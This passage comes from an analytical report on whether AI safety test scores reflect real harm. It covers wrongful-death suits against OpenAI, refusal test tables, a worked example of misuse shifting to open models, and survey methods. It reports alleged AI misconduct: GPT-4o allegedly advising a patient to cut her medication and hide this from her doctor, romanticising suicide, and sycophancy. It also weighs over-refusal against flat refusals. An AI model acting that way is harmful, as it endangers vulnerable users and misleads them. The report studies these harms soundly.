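However, the lawyers already knew the outcome when they went through the record. To judge whether 20 flagged messages a week should have triggered an intervention, one would also need to know how many other users reach that number and what happens to them, which one person's record can't show. If 50,000 people reach it in a week, a company would need a very large staff to review them all, and would have to decide what to do about those who were writing a novel.

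#### GPT-4o's test scores

GPT-4o had a perfect score on one self-harm test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a report on two other models, lists its results for comparison:

| Test | Score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test, self-harm | 1.000 | 0% |
| Harder test, self-harm intent | 0.849 | 15.1% |
| Harder test, self-harm instructions | 0.735 | 26.5% |

The plaintiffs make the same comparison in their complaint, using figures from the GPT-5 system card, and argue that testing with single prompts gave a false picture of safety. The harder test consists largely of long conversations, but OpenAI also made it more difficult in other ways, so length can't account for the whole drop. OpenAI may also have tested a different version of the model from the one Raine used.

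These results show that a model with a perfect score can still give violating answers. The court case is about whether the violating answers contributed to a death. OpenAI published the results from the harder testing in August 2025, four months after Raine died.

#### Whether a flat refusal would have been safer

The family also objects to a change in OpenAI's rules. According to the complaint, the company's guidelines called for ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content outright until May 2024. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources where relevant, and not end the conversation.

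The new rules would score worse than the old ones on a test that rewards refusals. The family also thinks they were a step backwards, and alleges that OpenAI made the change to keep people using the product. But an abrupt refusal may also hurt a distressed person, and nobody has randomly assigned people in crisis to the two policies. One death under the new rules therefore can't establish that fewer people would have died under the old ones, nor can 100 referrals establish that the new rules saved anyone.

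### Other lawsuits

Raine is now one of many cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI in the California courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the lawyers' motion, which discusses eight of the suits, including five wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48.

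Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. A judge could rule on that question without deciding whether a chatbot's answers contributed to anyone's death.

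The same applies to a federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself. In April 2026, a judge declined to dismiss or pause the case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the ruling was about overlap with the state cases, so it isn't evidence that the allegations are true.

In one of the newer suits, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned a reduction in her medication and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February 2026 after she stopped taking it. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it has since withdrawn the model. The allegations are unproven, but neither a toxicity score nor a refusal test made up of malicious requests would detect the kind of failure they describe.

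Wan's parents contrast OpenAI's rules on medical advice with its firmer rule against reproducing copyrighted text, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The Raine complaint similarly compares the rules on suicide with the copyright rule. If these accounts of the rules are right, firm refusals on copyright could produce a high refusal rate on any test that mixes the topics, as HarmBench does, despite weaker refusals on medical advice and suicide.

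Another suit in the group concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after the update that OpenAI credits with reducing bad responses about suicide by 65%. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he raised suicide. A 65% reduction leaves 35% of the bad responses, which could still be many conversations among more than 900 million weekly users, so the case wouldn't show that the update failed even if a court agreed with the family.

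On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed suits that mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the harms alleged in the complaints, which range from encouraging delusions and violence to giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. A test of refusals would cover only some of these harms.

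### When a refused user goes elsewhere

The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, describe a case in which the automated flag worked. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an 18-year-old's account for gun violence, and the company closed it. The user opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. In February 2026, according to the authorities, the user killed eight people.

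OpenAI says it didn't know about the second account until after the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that its investigators had recommended telling the police and that other staff overruled them. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes their account of how it made the decision. Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting.

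Closing an account is the strictest refusal a company has, since it refuses all later requests at once. In this case, it didn't keep the person off the company's product, yet it would have counted as a success in a table of refusals or closed accounts.

People who want to misuse a model can also switch to another. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were turning to cheap open models and to resold access to other models. Anyone can run an open model on their own computer without the developer's filters. Resold access makes account bans less effective, because a banned attacker can buy access through another account.

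If enough people switch, stricter refusals can even increase total misuse. Take 100 fraudsters who each send a chatbot ten requests. It answers 20% of them, and every answer is useful, so together they get 200 useful answers. The developer then halves the failure rate. If everyone stays, the total falls to 100. But suppose some of them become annoyed and move to an open model that answers everything, though only six answers in ten are any good:

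| Fraudsters who switch | Useful answers from the chatbot | Useful answers from the open model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| 20 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| 40 | 60 | 240 | 300 |

If 20 switch, the improvement has no overall benefit, and if 40 switch, it makes things worse. In every row, the chatbot's developer would see misuse of its own product fall by 50% or more. It would also lose track of the people who left, whom it might have caught by monitoring their accounts.

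This example assumes that the fraudsters hadn't thought of the open model. Many may already use it, in which case refusals drive few people to it. Others will give up when a chatbot refuses, particularly if they were acting on a whim.

The agency's report is good evidence that attackers have alternatives, but it doesn't establish that refusals led attackers to use them. Open models are cheap, which is reason enough to choose them. The trade in resold access suggests that open models aren't perfect substitutes, since nobody would pay for a restricted model if a free one worked equally well. Refusals by the most capable models may therefore still prevent some attacks. The number depends on how much these models help attackers (their "uplift"), measured against the open models available today rather than against a search engine.

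### Why rising counts don't show that scores fail

If safety scores improve while the number of reported incidents rises, it is natural to suspect the scores. But the number of recorded incidents is a product of several things:

recorded incidents = users × harm per user × share of cases that someone records

The first and last of these can grow faster than the middle one falls. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. With invented figures for the rest, the effect looks like this:

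| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 500 million | 1.2 billion |
| Serious cases per million users | 2 | 1 |
| Serious cases | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share that someone records | 5% | 15% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 180 |

The risk to each user has halved, so a safety score that also halved would have tracked that risk perfectly. But the number of people harmed has risen by 20%, and the number of recorded incidents has more than tripled.

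In a real example, the number of coordinated lawsuits rose from 12 in February 2026 to 33 in December, while OpenAI was reporting better results on several of its self-harm tests. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users for February. Usage grew by only about a third by September, so growth in usage alone can't account for most of the new suits.

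Delay and publicity probably explain much of the rest. According to the same update, the plaintiffs' lawyers had already told the court they would file a number of new cases. Families may not think of suing until they read about another family that did. People also sue long after the events. Wan's parents sued in October 2026 over a model that OpenAI had withdrawn from its consumer app in February, so their suit adds to the 2026 count but isn't evidence about the models people were using by then.

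Counts also depend on whether they are of lawsuits or events. Victims and witnesses of the Tumbler Ridge shooting have filed 37 suits over one event. The eight state suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and each covers many events. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, groups reports by event. It lists the Raine case as one incident with several reports, including OpenAI's own statement about the litigation. The entry's title uses the word "allegedly", so adding up entries would mix established harm with allegations that a court may reject.

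A falling count would be just as hard to interpret. Journalists may lose interest in a kind of incident once it becomes familiar, and a settlement may keep later cases out of the news.

To compare incidents with test scores, a researcher would have to sort the incidents by when they happened and which model was involved, then divide each model's count by how much people used it. The share of incidents that go unrecorded would also have to be about the same across models. Companies could supply the usage figures fairly easily, but the unrecorded share is much harder to estimate. Researchers could get some idea of it by checking how many incidents appear in both of two independently collected databases.

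### Asking people directly

A survey of a random sample of users doesn't depend on who sues or whom journalists write about. It includes people who had no trouble, so researchers can estimate the share of users who report harm. They could also ask about refused help, which rarely leads to a lawsuit or a news story.

Surveys are poor at measuring rare events. Suppose one user in 1,000 has come to serious harm through a chatbot's answer in the past year. A survey of 2,000 users would include about two of them. If 1% of the others also say yes, because they misread the question or remember something trivial, that adds about 20 people, and the measured rate would be 1.1% instead of 0.1%. If real harm then halved, the expected result would be 1.05%, a change too small for a survey of this size to detect.

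More common problems are easier to measure with surveys. If 10% of users had a legitimate request refused and it caused them real trouble, a survey of 2,000 users would measure that to within about 1.3 percentage points, and a fall to 5% would be clear. Surveys are therefore better suited to measuring over-refusal than deaths or injuries, which is useful because incident records are weakest on over-refusal.

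Survey answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. If people are asked whether a chatbot has ever harmed them, one will think of an insult and another of a hospital visit. A better question would specify a period and a consequence, such as losing money or needing medical treatment after following a chatbot's advice. For refusals, the survey should ask what the person needed, why they needed it, and what they did next. A refusal does very little harm if the person found the answer elsewhere in a minute, but it may do a lot if they went without it.

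Studies of refusals have so far been much smaller than this. *Beyond the Single Turn* had 32 users, which is enough to learn what a refusal feels like but too few to estimate how many people refusals hurt. Surveys that cover only use provide a denominator for calculating exposure, such as the 5.4 million Americans aged 12 to 21 who have turned to generative AI for mental health advice, but they don't record how those people fared.

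Self-reports miss some of the worst harm. People who died can't answer, and people in hospital are unlikely to. A teenager may not want to describe suicidal thoughts to an interviewer with a parent in the next room. People can also report only the harm they know about. Someone who got a wrong answer about a drug interaction may blame their symptoms on the illness, and someone a chatbot refused to help can't know what an answer would have changed.

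Sycophancy is especially hard to detect by asking users about harm. The users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the April 2025 update, and most would presumably have said it was doing them no harm if asked that week. Trials of emotional dependence avoid some of this problem by questioning the same people before and after several weeks of use. A large survey could do the same by returning to its participants after a few months and asking about their sleep, money and health without mentioning chatbots. If participants also agreed to share their chat records, researchers could check whether those who got more violating answers, or more refusals, were worse off later. They still wouldn't know whether the answers or the problems came first, because people who are already struggling ask different questions.
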